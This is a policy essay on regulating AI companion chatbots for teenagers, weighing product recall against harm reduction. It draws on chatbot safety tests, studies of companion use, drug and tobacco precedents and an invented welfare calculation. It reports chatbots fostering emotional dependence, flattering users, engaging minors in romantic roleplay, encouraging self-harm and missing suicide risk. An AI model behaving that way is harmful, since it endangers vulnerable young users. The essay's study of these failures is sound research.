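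The GUARD Act has not become law. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, a Senate committee in August advanced four other proposals on children's online safety, including some on chatbots, that conflict with a package the House has already passed. For now the states are setting the rules, and twelve had passed a chatbot safety law by July.

### Whether instructions change what chatbots do

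All these laws rest on the assumption that companies can change a chatbot's behaviour towards minors without taking the chatbot away from them. The largest test of that assumption, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covered 18 chatbot models, accessed through the companies' developer interfaces. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios, such as a teenager hinting at suicidal thoughts or asking for a diagnosis. An AI model then played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and a second model scored each conversation against 22 safety criteria.

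The researchers varied the teenager's behaviour, such as whether the teenager accepted or refused a suggestion to talk to a parent, and kept the rest of the scenario the same. They ran each version with and without a "teen-aware" prompt, a standing instruction that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and directed the chatbot to explain that it wasn't human, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, and encourage support from trusted people. This produced 32,555 conversations in total.

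| Share of cases in which chatbots failed | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Response to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Response to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The prompt helped most with the relationship problems that New York's law targets. When the simulated teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt and by only 1.6 with it. Adding a paragraph of instructions costs a company almost nothing, so these results are good evidence for targeted design change.

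The prompt reduced failures, but few replies on emotional dependence fully met the standard. The share that only partly met it rose from 42% to 67%, which implies that full passes rose from about 4% to about 18%. A law that applies "at any point" in a conversation requires much more than a prompt can achieve. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the time without the prompt, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% of the time with it. Regulators would therefore do better to set standards for results, as New York's law does, than to require a particular instruction.

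The prompt did not improve how models handled indirect suicide risk or self-harm, where a chatbot has to notice a hint and follow it up. New York's limits on questions and memory could make both noticing and following up harder. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models produce before they reply. Models that noticed a risk but didn't plan all the necessary steps failed 58% of the time, close to the 66% for those that missed it. Those that planned every step failed 14% of the time, though easier cases may explain part of that gap. Still, a rule that lists the steps, such as asking about immediate safety, would probably work better than a general duty to be alert.

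Simulated teenagers are an imperfect substitute for real ones, and no adolescents checked whether the conversations were realistic. The scoring model's judgments usually matched clinicians', but mostly on the easier question of whether a criterion applied. The test also left out companion apps such as Replika, whose characters might follow a safety instruction less reliably than a plain assistant does. Mock and colleagues scored only safety, so their results don't show whether teenagers would find the safer chatbot comforting.

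### Long relationships and riskier roles

Twenty exchanges are also too few to show how a chatbot changes over a long relationship. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from real conversations with Replika, Character.AI and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. They sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they showed and the replies by type. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goals from its behaviour, to estimate how likely each type of reply was in each situation.

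When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical help, and Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask a question. Only the GPT-4.1 data covered the same people over time, with 110 participants talking to the chatbot weekly for four weeks. Over that time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set limits or referred them elsewhere instead of challenging them.

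A pre-release audit like the one California requires could miss this drift unless the testers came back week after week. If the drift depends on what the chatbot remembers, New York's memory rule might reduce it, but Chu and colleagues compared existing products and didn't test any rule. More than half of the messages in their data came from 47 Replika conversations, so the differences between products are less certain than the size of the collection suggests.

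Lawmakers could also vary the rules by the role a companion plays. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose stricter requirements for high-risk roles, such as romantic companions. They used a language model to find 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions in 248,830 Reddit posts, then labelled each description with a role and any signs of behavioural addiction.

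Their results make it hard to say which roles those are. Romantic partners were associated with strong attachment (15%) and with using the chatbot to manage moods (38%). But disruption to daily life, such as damage to relationships or work, appeared most often with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). This somewhat supports New York's decision to forbid professional and authority roles along with romantic ones. However, it is unclear whether the coaches caused the disruption, because people whose lives are already in disorder have more reason to want one. The researchers inferred every sign from what users chose to post, and human annotators agreed with the model's addiction labels about 80% of the time.

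One post in the collection describes a user who told a companion called Riku some good news. Riku replied that the user should share it with real people too, which shocked the user. Many psychologists would approve of that advice, and a company following New York's law might well program its companions to give it, but coming from a familiar character it sounded like a rebuff.

Researchers could measure such reactions, along with any benefits, by surveying teenagers in New York and neighbouring New Jersey in December, before the law takes effect on 1 January, and again in the spring. They could ask the teenagers about loneliness, self-harm, time with friends and which chatbots they use. If only New York's teenagers changed, the law would be the most likely reason. The comparison would fail if companies applied New York's rules to the whole country, which may be simpler for them than running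 two versions.

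## Product recall and harm reduction as models for regulators

A regulator often has to act before anyone knows whether a companion feature does more harm than good. Public health offers two models. Product recall treats a harmful companion like a car with faulty brakes, which the manufacturer must take off the market until it has fixed them. Harm reduction assumes that many people will keep using companions in some form and looks for the measure that would leave them least harmed.

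### Recall until safe

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, makes the case for recall in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a Brookings policy brief that presents her own views. Bernstein, who has long argued for regulating addictive technology, sorts the harms of AI companions into three layers.

- **Missing guardrails.** Some chatbots have encouraged self-harm, drawn minors into sexual roleplay or fed users' delusions.
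- **Design for engagement.** Companies that earn more when people stay longer build chatbots that seem human and flatter their users, which makes people attached to them. Adolescents are more susceptible because the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop before those that control impulses.
- **Lost social skills.** Children learn from disagreement and embarrassment with other children, and a companion that is always available and reassuring spares them both. Adults may lose skills they already have.

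The evidence for these layers is uneven. Court cases and chat logs document missing guardrails, while the claim about lost skills rests largely on research into how children normally develop. Bernstein disputes the argument that shy teenagers can practise on companions, citing early research in which those with weak social skills were the most likely to retreat to companions. That is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that the chatbots weakened anyone's skills.

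Most laws so far require guardrails, such as crisis referrals. Bernstein prefers to keep minors away from companions altogether, because that addresses all three layers. Bernstein would require companies to get approval before launching new companions and to show that the products stay within guardrails, do not encourage excessive use and do not displace human relationships. American regulators now treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use, whereas Bernstein would look at its effect on health.

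Recall would deal with companions already on the market. Congress would have to give the power to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission or a new body, since no agency has it today. Companies would also have to report harms and changes in use, such as rising daily hours. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that manufacturers act because an agency could force them to. Carmakers can already carry out some recalls by software update, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature the same way.

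Bernstein answers people who call this a ban by saying that it is neither total nor permanent. Customer-service and travel chatbots would stay, and a companion could return once its maker had redesigned it. The FDA initially declines more than a third of drug applications, listing the problems to fix, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. On this view, the GUARD Act is effectively a recall, as was the New York bill that has since become law.

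Product recall is a better model for some measures than for others. A driver whose car is recalled for faulty brakes gets it back repaired. Under the GUARD Act, a companion product could be offered to minors again only if it stopped being a companion. An order to fix a particular defect, such as replies that encourage self-harm, is closer to a recall because the repaired product would still be a companion.

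Proving safety would also be difficult. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a harm of 0.1 standard deviations, a company with a harmless product would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups. Showing that a companion doesn't disrupt a child's social development would take years and require the company to give the companion to some children. A large company could afford these studies, but a small one with a safer product might not be able to.

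Another weakness is that Bernstein's three conditions for approval give a companion no credit for its benefits. Drug regulators approve chemotherapy even though it makes patients very ill, because it also treats their cancer. If a companion comforted an isolated teenager, that would not count in its favor. Bernstein does cite a study in which 3% of participants said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, but only in a footnote. A test based on net welfare would have to weigh such reports against the harms.

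### The case against bans

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose stated mission is to promote policies that accelerate innovation, worries more about what children would lose. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* argues that a ban would take away support at any hour and a place to practise social skills, force adults through age checks, and cover general assistants not designed as companions. It recommends telling families what kinds of conversation a companion might have and giving parents better controls.

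Ambrose, an ITIF policy analyst, later proposed safeguards. A parent would mark a device once as a child's, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that mark, so nobody would need to show ID. Parents could limit time spent, flattery and rewards for logging in. Chatbots would have to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and those offering mental health care would have to meet standards comparable to a human professional's. Companies would disclose paid content, and Congress would fund research on how companions affect children.

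Neither ITIF paper discusses recall, but some of their arguments apply to it. Ambrose rejects comparisons with tobacco because every cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ. The clinicians' test with simulated teenagers supports this, since the models' failure rates varied widely. Ambrose's argument works well against barring minors from the whole category, but less well against recalling a particular product that has failed a test.

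Ambrose also defends flattery on the grounds that users prefer it, even from models that give bad advice. This defense relies on a study in the journal Science, and Bernstein appears to cite the same study as evidence that flattery makes people more dependent. Users can prefer flattery and also become more dependent because of it. Their preference shows that they would miss the flattery, which counts against removing it, but it doesn't show that the flattery was good for them.

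The main problem with parental controls is that they need attentive parents. Bernstein points out that children routinely get around such controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. An optional mark on a device doesn't protect a child whose parents never set it. Ambrose also recognises the risk that chat logs could expose teenagers to parents who don't have their best interests at heart.

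### How harm reduction decides

Health workers developed harm reduction largely around illegal drugs, with measures such as methadone, a prescribed substitute for heroin. Its first principle is to help people in their current situation, whether or not they mean to quit. A school counsellor who applied this to AI companions might ask a pupil what the nightly chats provide and help them find some of it elsewhere, while the chats continue.

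The second principle is to rank measures by how much harm they prevent, not by how much they restrict. Improving how companions respond to hints of suicide might rank above banning romantic features, even though a ban would look tougher. The third is to avoid driving people to worse substitutes, so a regulator would find out where users are likely to go before removing a feature.

Harm reduction supports removing a product when most users would stop or move to something safer and no milder measure would prevent as much harm. A regulator taking this approach would first estimate how many users would switch to another product and how harmful that product would be, as in the Character.AI example, and then compare removal with a redesign.

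| | Recall | Harm reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The product has a defect | The product meets a need or a habit |
| When the evidence is unclear | Keep it off the market | Keep it available and reduce the worst risks |
| Who has to produce evidence | The company | Whoever proposes the restriction |
| Why substitutes matter | They make enforcement harder | They can make the measure do more harm than good |
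| Typical mistake | Users move to something worse | A harmful product stays on sale for years |

Harm reduction can fail seriously when companies adopt its language without reducing harm. Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes as a milder choice, but smokers who switched to them gained little or nothing. An AI companion company could likewise announce a few wellbeing features and keep the design that makes people dependent. Regulators therefore need to measure the results of harm reduction as much as those of a recall.

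### Cutting opioid doses

Several measures in drug and tobacco policy show what happens when people lose something they rely on. As overdose deaths rose in the United States, many doctors lowered the doses of patients who had taken opioid painkillers for years, a process called tapering. Some health systems and states went further and set dose limits with few exceptions, which is close to a blanket withdrawal.

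Alicia Agnoli and her colleagues at the University of California, Davis, examined insurance records for 113,618 patients who had taken a stable opioid dose equal to at least 50 milligrams of morphine a day for a year. They compared emergency visits and hospital admissions after a dose reduction with those before or without one. UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) reports 68% more overdose events and twice as many mental health crises after tapering. The overdose count included alcohol intoxication and physical withdrawal symptoms. Physician's Weekly's *Opioid tapering tied to higher risk for overdose mental health crisis* gives the rates as 9.3 overdose events per 100 patients a year after tapering and 5.5 otherwise.

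Faster dose reductions carried more risk, but slowing down had limited benefit. According to a passage from *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* on Drug War Facts, every tapering speed above the slowest, under 10% a month, had higher rates of these outcomes.

Doctors did not choose these patients at random and may have cut doses for people already in trouble. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) excluded anyone with signs of opioid misuse, which left 199,836 people. Over about ten months, the estimated risk of an opioid overdose, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt was 0.96% on a stable dose and 1.10% with tapering, or about one extra event for every 670 patients. Among people on at least 200 milligrams a day, the risk was 1.25% on a stable dose and 1.64% with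 tapering, but among those on 50 to 89 milligrams, it was no higher with tapering.

The harm from opioid tapering can also last. In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) compared 19,377 patients before and after their doses were reduced. Mental health crises were 52% more frequent a year or more after tapering began, and the increase persisted for up to two years. The researchers had expected the risks to be lower by then, once the disruption had passed. Patients who had stopped completely had no significant increase, though they may have been in better health to begin with.

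Tapering looks better when doctors start it early. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* followed patients who had only recently begun long-term, high-dose treatment. Tapering within three months was associated with a lower risk of overdose over the following year, and an initial dose reduction of 20% to 40% was associated with a 60% lower risk. This supports Bernstein's argument that delaying removal makes it harder, because users form attachments in the meantime. It also supports closing a feature to new users while existing ones keep it, as Replika eventually did after reversing its removal. That approach doesn't settle what to do for people who are already attached.

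### The OxyContin that users couldn't crush

OxyContin releases a strong opioid over 12 hours, but people who misused it could crush the pill and get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve and stopped supplying the old one. Patients who swallowed their pills whole still got pain relief. A similar change to an AI companion would be called a targeted design change.

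Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states to measure the effects of the new OxyContin pill. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Heroin deaths followed almost the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states until 2010, then rose faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The new pill may explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

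A rise in heroin deaths largely offset the fall in deaths from other opioids, so the new pill had no effect on total overdose deaths. Other researchers object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that the earlier rise was slight and can't explain the sudden change that year.

Even a minority of users can cancel the gain by switching to something worse. In an earlier survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% of 153 OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin. That is less than a quarter of the whole group, but heroin is far more dangerous. Abby Alpert told the American Economic Association that treating people's underlying demand might work better than cutting off one drug. For companions, that would mean helping lonely users as well as changing the app.

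### Flavoured vapes and cigarettes

Vaping is a closer parallel in one respect, because the product is legal and lawmakers worry mainly about its appeal to the young. Several American states have restricted flavoured e-cigarettes. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) used survey answers from 376,963 people aged 18 to 29 to compare changes in states with and without restrictions. In states with restrictions, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points, relative to the other states.

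Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful vaping is compared with smoking. On average, experts estimate that vaping takes away 37% as much healthy life as smoking. By that estimate, 3.6 fewer daily vapers among 100 young adults would prevent as much harm as 1.3 fewer smokers (3.6 × 0.37), but the restriction adds 2.2 smokers. Vaping would have to be about 61% as harmful as smoking for the two effects to balance. A harm-reduction regulator would probably reject the restriction for this age group and look for another way to reduce vaping.

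The evidence on minors is much less clear. Friedman (2021), in *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales*, compared high school students in San Francisco, which banned all flavoured tobacco, with students in seven other school districts. Among the 95,843 students under 18 who answered the question on smoking, the odds of recent smoking in San Francisco more than doubled after the ban, relative to the change elsewhere. In 2019, 6.2% of the San Francisco students had smoked in the past month, compared with 2.8% in the other districts.

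Critics objected that the students had answered the survey before the city began enforcing the ban, in January 2019 according to Mass General. *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery* describes Friedman's reply that the result held when the analysis used the date the ban took legal effect.

Later studies have found less substitution among teenagers. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* reports that smoking among youths in states with restrictions was 1.8 points above its expected trend in 2021 but not in 2023. Among young adults, it was still 3.2 points above trend in 2023. TRDRP's *UC San Diego Study Links Flavored Tobacco Bans to Lower Youth Vaping* reports that 6.2% of students vaped in Californian areas with a ban, compared with 7.7% elsewhere, and that youth smoking was about the same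 in both.

A ban can still bring a net benefit when some users switch to other products. The United States banned cigarettes with flavours other than menthol in 2009. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* reports that over the following four years, youth smoking fell by 17% and use of cigars, pipes and smokeless tobacco rose by 14%, but the chance that a young person used any tobacco fell by 6%. Restrictions may work better for minors than for adults if fewer minors have settled habits, but the vaping studies didn't test that explanation.

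### A painkiller whose removal saved lives

Co-proxamol was a common British painkiller with a narrow margin between an effective dose and a lethal one. Between 1997 and 1999 it accounted for about a fifth of drug-poisoning suicides in England and Wales. In January 2005 the authorities announced that it would be withdrawn by the end of 2007. Until then, doctors were not to start new patients on it and were to move existing patients to suitable alternatives, though those who had difficulty switching could stay on it.

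*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths up to 2010 with the earlier trend. Suicides with the painkiller co-proxamol were 61% lower than expected, about 500 fewer in six years. Suicides with co-proxamol alone fell from 189 in 2004 to 8 in 2010. Doctors prescribed more of several other painkillers, but deaths from those drugs did not rise significantly.

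Deaths from the most likely substitutes for co-proxamol indicate that its withdrawal saved lives. They are better evidence than suicides by all methods, in which Hawton and colleagues found no detectable change. That result doesn't show that people switched to other methods, because the withdrawal prevented about 21 co-proxamol suicides a quarter, out of roughly 1,130 suicides in total. The margin of error on that total was around 90 in either direction, far too wide for a change of 21 to show up.

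Ireland withdrew the same drug at once in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* reports that hospital visits for overdoses involving it were 84% lower over the next three years, while sales of similar prescription painkillers rose by 48% in the first year. Both approaches worked, and the British one also gave patients time to change. These results don't show which speed is better, because the Irish researchers counted hospital visits and the British ones counted deaths.

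Limiting access to a product without removing it has a more disputed record. In 1998 the United Kingdom restricted how many paracetamol tablets a shop could sell in one pack. Average annual deaths from paracetamol poisoning fell from 212 to 154 (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*). However, *Interrupted time-series analysis of regulations to reduce paracetamol (acetaminophen) poisoning* found little evidence that paracetamol deaths fell more than deaths from other poisons. Researchers who followed the figures for 11 years did attribute a significant reduction to the limits.

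An Australian study, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses but suggests they would do little about repeated ones. Time limits on AI companions may have the same weakness. A pause could stop a tired teenager from chatting until three in the morning but do little for someone who comes back every night because they have nobody else.

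### Where the comparison with companions holds

Like opioid patients and smokers, companion users are attached to something that others see as replaceable. The most attached users probably face the greatest danger from sudden removal, as do opioid patients on the highest doses. An average over all users would hide what happens to the most attached, as it would have for the last users of GPT-4o. A regulator who expects removal to be easy for most people should still plan for the few who use a companion for hours every day.

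Companion users can find a substitute even more easily than OxyContin users could, because they can install another app in a minute instead of having to find a heroin dealer. Bernstein proposes that app stores and payment companies block products that break the rules, which would deter many casual users but wouldn't reach a chatbot on an ordinary website. Unlike heroin, the nearest substitute may be safer than the product it replaces, if it is a general assistant that handles distress well.

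The comparison does not hold for physical dependence, which nobody has shown in companion users. Opioid patients lose their tolerance when their doses fall, so returning to the old dose can kill them, and their pain may also come back. A user who returns to a chatbot after a month away faces no such danger. The 68% rise in overdose events therefore cannot be used to estimate how many companion users a removal would harm. The rise in mental health crises is more relevant, but only as a reason to monitor users for at least a year after a removal, rather than a few weeks.

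Makers can also change a companion faster than a drug. Nobody could make co-proxamol safe overnight, so removal was the realistic choice. A chatbot company can change how its product responds to self-harm within hours, try the change on a tenth of users and reverse it the next day. That weakens the case for removing a whole companion while its maker repairs one fault. But a company can undo a safety measure just as easily after approval, which is why Bernstein wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use.

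Unlike a car recall that updates the brake software, a quick fix to an AI companion can cause its users grief. Replika's users grieved when an update changed their companions' manner. A regulator who orders an overnight fix should therefore specify which behaviour has to change and ask the company to leave the rest of the character alone.

Regulators also lack a common measure of harm for AI companions. Experts can estimate that vaping is 37% as harmful as smoking, and death certificates record deaths from co-proxamol. Nobody has ranked companions by harm, so a harm-reduction regulator can't yet say whether moving from Replika to another app leaves a person better or worse off. Safety tests on simulated conversations could provide a first ranking, though only of the chatbots' replies.

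The precedents also suggest asking whether users want the harmful part of a feature. People who misused OxyContin wanted the rush that the reformulated pill blocked, and many looked for it elsewhere. Co-proxamol patients wanted pain relief, which safer drugs could provide. Few people want a companion app to beg them not to leave or encourage them to hurt themselves, so a company can probably remove those behaviours without losing many users to riskier apps. Many users came for affection and romance, however, and a regulator who removes them should expect some users to look for them elsewhere.

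## The three options compared in one worked calculation

The benefit lost, the harm prevented, substitution and the transition cost can all go into one sum. For blanket withdrawal, the net effect on a group of users is

*N* × [(1 − *s*) × (*H* − *B*) − *T*]

*N* is the number of users in the group, and *s* is the share who would move to another product. *H* and *B* are the harm and benefit the companion brings an average group member over a year, and *T* is the transition cost. A regulator calculates this for each group and adds up the results. A positive total means withdrawal does more good than harm.

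In the formula, the substitute is exactly as beneficial and as harmful as the original, so the disruption is the only change for people who switch. This is why *T* applies to everyone. The formula also treats withdrawal as ending all the harm to people who don't switch, which favors withdrawal.

### A companion with 100,000 users

All numbers in this example are invented. One unit is one point on a 100-point well-being scale, lasting one month. Each of the companion's 95,000 typical users gains 2 units a year from using it, loses 1 unit a year to its harms, and would lose 1 unit in the transition. Each of its 5,000 vulnerable users gains 3 units a year, loses 15 units a year, and would lose 4 units in the transition. In both groups, 30% would switch to another product.

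Withdrawal leaves each typical user 1.7 units worse off (0.7 × (1 − 2) − 1), or −161,500 for the group. Each vulnerable user is 4.4 units better off (0.7 × (15 − 3) − 4), or +22,000 for the group. The total is −139,500.

Suppose instead that the targeted design change halves harm, cuts benefit by a fifth, causes no disruption and drives nobody away. A typical user avoids 0.5 units of harm and loses 0.4 of benefit, a net gain of 0.1. A vulnerable user gains 6.9. The total is +44,000.

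The effect of an at-risk restriction depends on how accurately it identifies vulnerable users. If it restricts 80% of them, 4,000 people gain 4.4 units each. If it also wrongly restricts 5% of typical users, 4,750 people lose 1.7 units each. The net gain is 9,525 units. About 46% of the people restricted are vulnerable, compared with 12% in the ChatGPT example, because vulnerable users are far more common here.

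The redesign ranks first, but the calculation assumes that it causes no disruption. An average transition loss of 0.35 units per user would put the restriction ahead, and a loss of 0.44 would leave the redesign with no net benefit. A two-point drop for a single week is a loss of about that size, and Replika's users reported far worse after the February 2023 update.

### What changes the ranking

If the harm to each vulnerable user rises from 15 to 60 and nothing else changes, all three options come out positive and the redesign still ranks first. With that higher harm, a redesign that cut harm by only 10% would do slightly more damage than good, because it would still remove a fifth of everyone's benefit.

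| Invented scenario | Blanket withdrawal | Redesign | At-risk restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −139,500 | +44,000 | +9,525 |
| Vulnerable users' harm is 60 | +18,000 | +156,500 | +135,525 |
| Same, but redesign cuts harm by only 10% | +18,000 | −1,500 | +135,525 |
| Same, and typical users' harm is 4 | +217,500 | +27,000 | +145,500 |

Withdrawal comes first only in the last row. Typical users there are harmed more than they benefit, so a restriction aimed at the vulnerable leaves most of the harm in place, and no effective redesign is available. A redesign that halved the harm in that row would score +299,000 and beat withdrawal. Severe harm to a small group does not by itself justify taking the companion from everyone, as long as the company can find most of that group.

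The French trial by Fréget and colleagues and the Character.AI panel by Zhang and colleagues suggest that typical users could well be net losers, though neither proves it for people who chose their own companion.

If vulnerable users move to a product that is twice as harmful and equally comforting, the effect of removal in the starting example changes from a gain of 4.4 units per vulnerable user to a loss of 0.1. Withdrawal and restriction would then both do net harm, as some of the drug and tobacco measures may have done.

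The options can also be combined, but the order matters. Once a redesign has halved the harm in the starting example, cutting off a vulnerable user gains 3.6 units but causes 4 units of disruption, so the restriction is no longer worth adding. At a harm of 60, the restriction is still worth adding. A company that redesigns first and then recalculates may find that it doesn't need to restrict anyone.

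### Measuring the unknowns

Social media researchers have already found ways to measure most of these quantities. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and paid the rest to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. Because everyone gave up the platform for a while, both groups felt that they were in the same kind of study, so they were less likely to report what the researchers hoped to hear.

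People who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. The average psychological intervention improves emotional state by about 0.27.

The same experiment measured substitution by tracking participants' phone use with their permission. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it on other apps. Earlier studies had relied on self-reports, which had not made this clear. A regulator who wants to know where companion users would go should therefore track the phone use of a sample of them instead of asking.

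A trial like this on companion users would measure everything inside the formula's square brackets at once, since people who stop also miss the companion and switch apps. A regulator considering withdrawal doesn't need to know harm and benefit separately. To evaluate a redesign, the trial needs another group that gets the redesigned companion, because the redesign removes different shares of the harm and the benefit. Surveys in the first weeks would measure most of the transition cost, and surveys months later would measure the effects that remained after it faded.

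When Zhao and colleagues used this design with ChatGPT users, loneliness fell but mood did not change, so a regulator who measured only mood would have recorded no effect. People who had held their accounts longer gained more from stopping, but minutes of daily use made no difference. If companion users are similar, a restriction triggered by long daily use would miss many people who would benefit.

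The trial was also limited to people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Among those assigned to two weeks without it who were still in the study at the end, 81% fully complied. The most attached companion users would probably refuse to take part, so they would be missing from the results. Researchers could offer larger sums to a random sample of those who refuse, to see whether they fare differently.

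The harder problem is that no trial so far has been precise enough to detect a net benefit as small as the 1 unit that typical users had in the example. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations is 1.2 points, or about 14 units over a year. If withdrawing a companion improved typical users' well-being by as much as leaving Facebook did, and the improvement lasted all year, withdrawal would gain about 1.3 million units, far more than any figure in the table. If the companion instead benefited them by that much, withdrawal would lose about 1.3 million units. Typical users are 95% of the total, so their average effect is the most important number to measure, even though it is small.

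### Well-being or willingness to pay

Economists often measure a product's benefit by what people would pay to have it or would accept to give it up. For social media, these measures conflict with measures of well-being. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes an earlier experiment led by Hunt Allcott in which 2,743 Facebook users named the payment they would need to leave for a month. The median was $100. Those who were paid to leave became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The median payment they said they would need for a second month was about $86.

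People who felt better after leaving Facebook still asked for money to stay off it. Sunstein offers several possible reasons, all speculative. They may have started from the price they first gave and adjusted it only a little. The improvement may have been too small for them to notice or connect with Facebook. They may not have wanted to be the only one off Facebook. Or Facebook may have given them things they value that a happiness questionnaire doesn't measure, such as news of friends or political knowledge, the one measure on which those who left did worse.

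How the question is asked matters even more. In a national survey by Sunstein, Facebook users would pay a median of $5 a month to use it but would need $99 to stop. For most goods, the second figure is about double the first. Some of those who offered little may have been protesting a fee for something free, and others may have considered Facebook a waste of time. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, argue that the payment people would accept is the right measure for something they already have. That would make it the right measure for removing a feature, while the price they would pay suits deciding whether to allow a new product.

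Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American chatbot users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve. The median user would need about $11, but the mean was $124.50, and 12% turned down $500. The offers were hypothetical and most people used the tools for information, so these figures don't measure the value of companions. They do show that a few users can hold most of a product's value, so a total across all users has to be calculated from the mean rather than the median.

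Payments can also mislead because people use some products only to avoid being left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked over 1,000 American college students to value four weeks of TikTok and Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students they would later draw a random sum and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would take it. A student who named a false price could then only miss a deal they wanted or end up with one they didn't.

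TikTok users needed to be paid an average of $55 to leave the app by themselves, but they would have paid $24 for everyone on campus, themselves included, to leave. A regulator who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok made these students better off, even though many of them wished it didn't exist.

That trap probably matters less for companions, because people without one aren't left out of what their friends are doing. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) argue in *Demand for Conversational AI* that companions have the opposite problem, because stigma makes people hide their interest. In their experiment with 1,989 Americans, romance attracted the least interest of five uses for a chatbot, and people thought others were more interested in it than they were. Ash and colleagues attribute this gap to stigma, and after correcting for it they estimate that a free romantic companion has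 a positive value to consumers. The correction depends on that interpretation, and people may simply be wrong about how many others want an AI lover.

Emotional dependence distorts payments in the other direction. A user who can't bear to be without a companion would demand the largest sum to give it up, so the method would count the worst dependence as the greatest benefit. The method also gives more weight to a rich user's comfort than to a poor user's. Well-being, measured in a randomised trial, should therefore be the main measure. Payments are still a useful check. If people feel no worse after a month without a companion but still want a lot of money to stay off it, researchers should find out whether they are dependent or whether the questionnaire missed something they care about.

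American tobacco regulators have faced the same dispute. According to *FDA Is Imposing Moral Preferences Under the Guise of Science*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated that smokers' lost pleasure would offset between 10% and 93% of one rule's health benefits. Critics argued that the FDA should ignore nearly all of that pleasure, and in 2016 the agency stopped counting it explicitly. In the starting example, ignoring benefits would move withdrawal from −139,500 to +4,000. The redesign would still rank first, at +85,000, so even a regulator who gives comfort no weight would have a reason to prefer it.

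### Deaths that no trial can detect

A few deaths could raise the harm to vulnerable users from 15 to 60. If someone who dies would otherwise have lived another 50 years at 75 points out of 100, the loss is 45,000 units (75 × 600 months). Five deaths a year among the 5,000 vulnerable users would add 225,000 units, or an average of 45 per user.

No trial would find those deaths. In a trial the size and length of the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the expected number of extra deaths would be about 0.1. If 15 in 100,000 people would die by suicide in a year without a companion and 20 in 100,000 would with one, researchers would need to follow about 1.1 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

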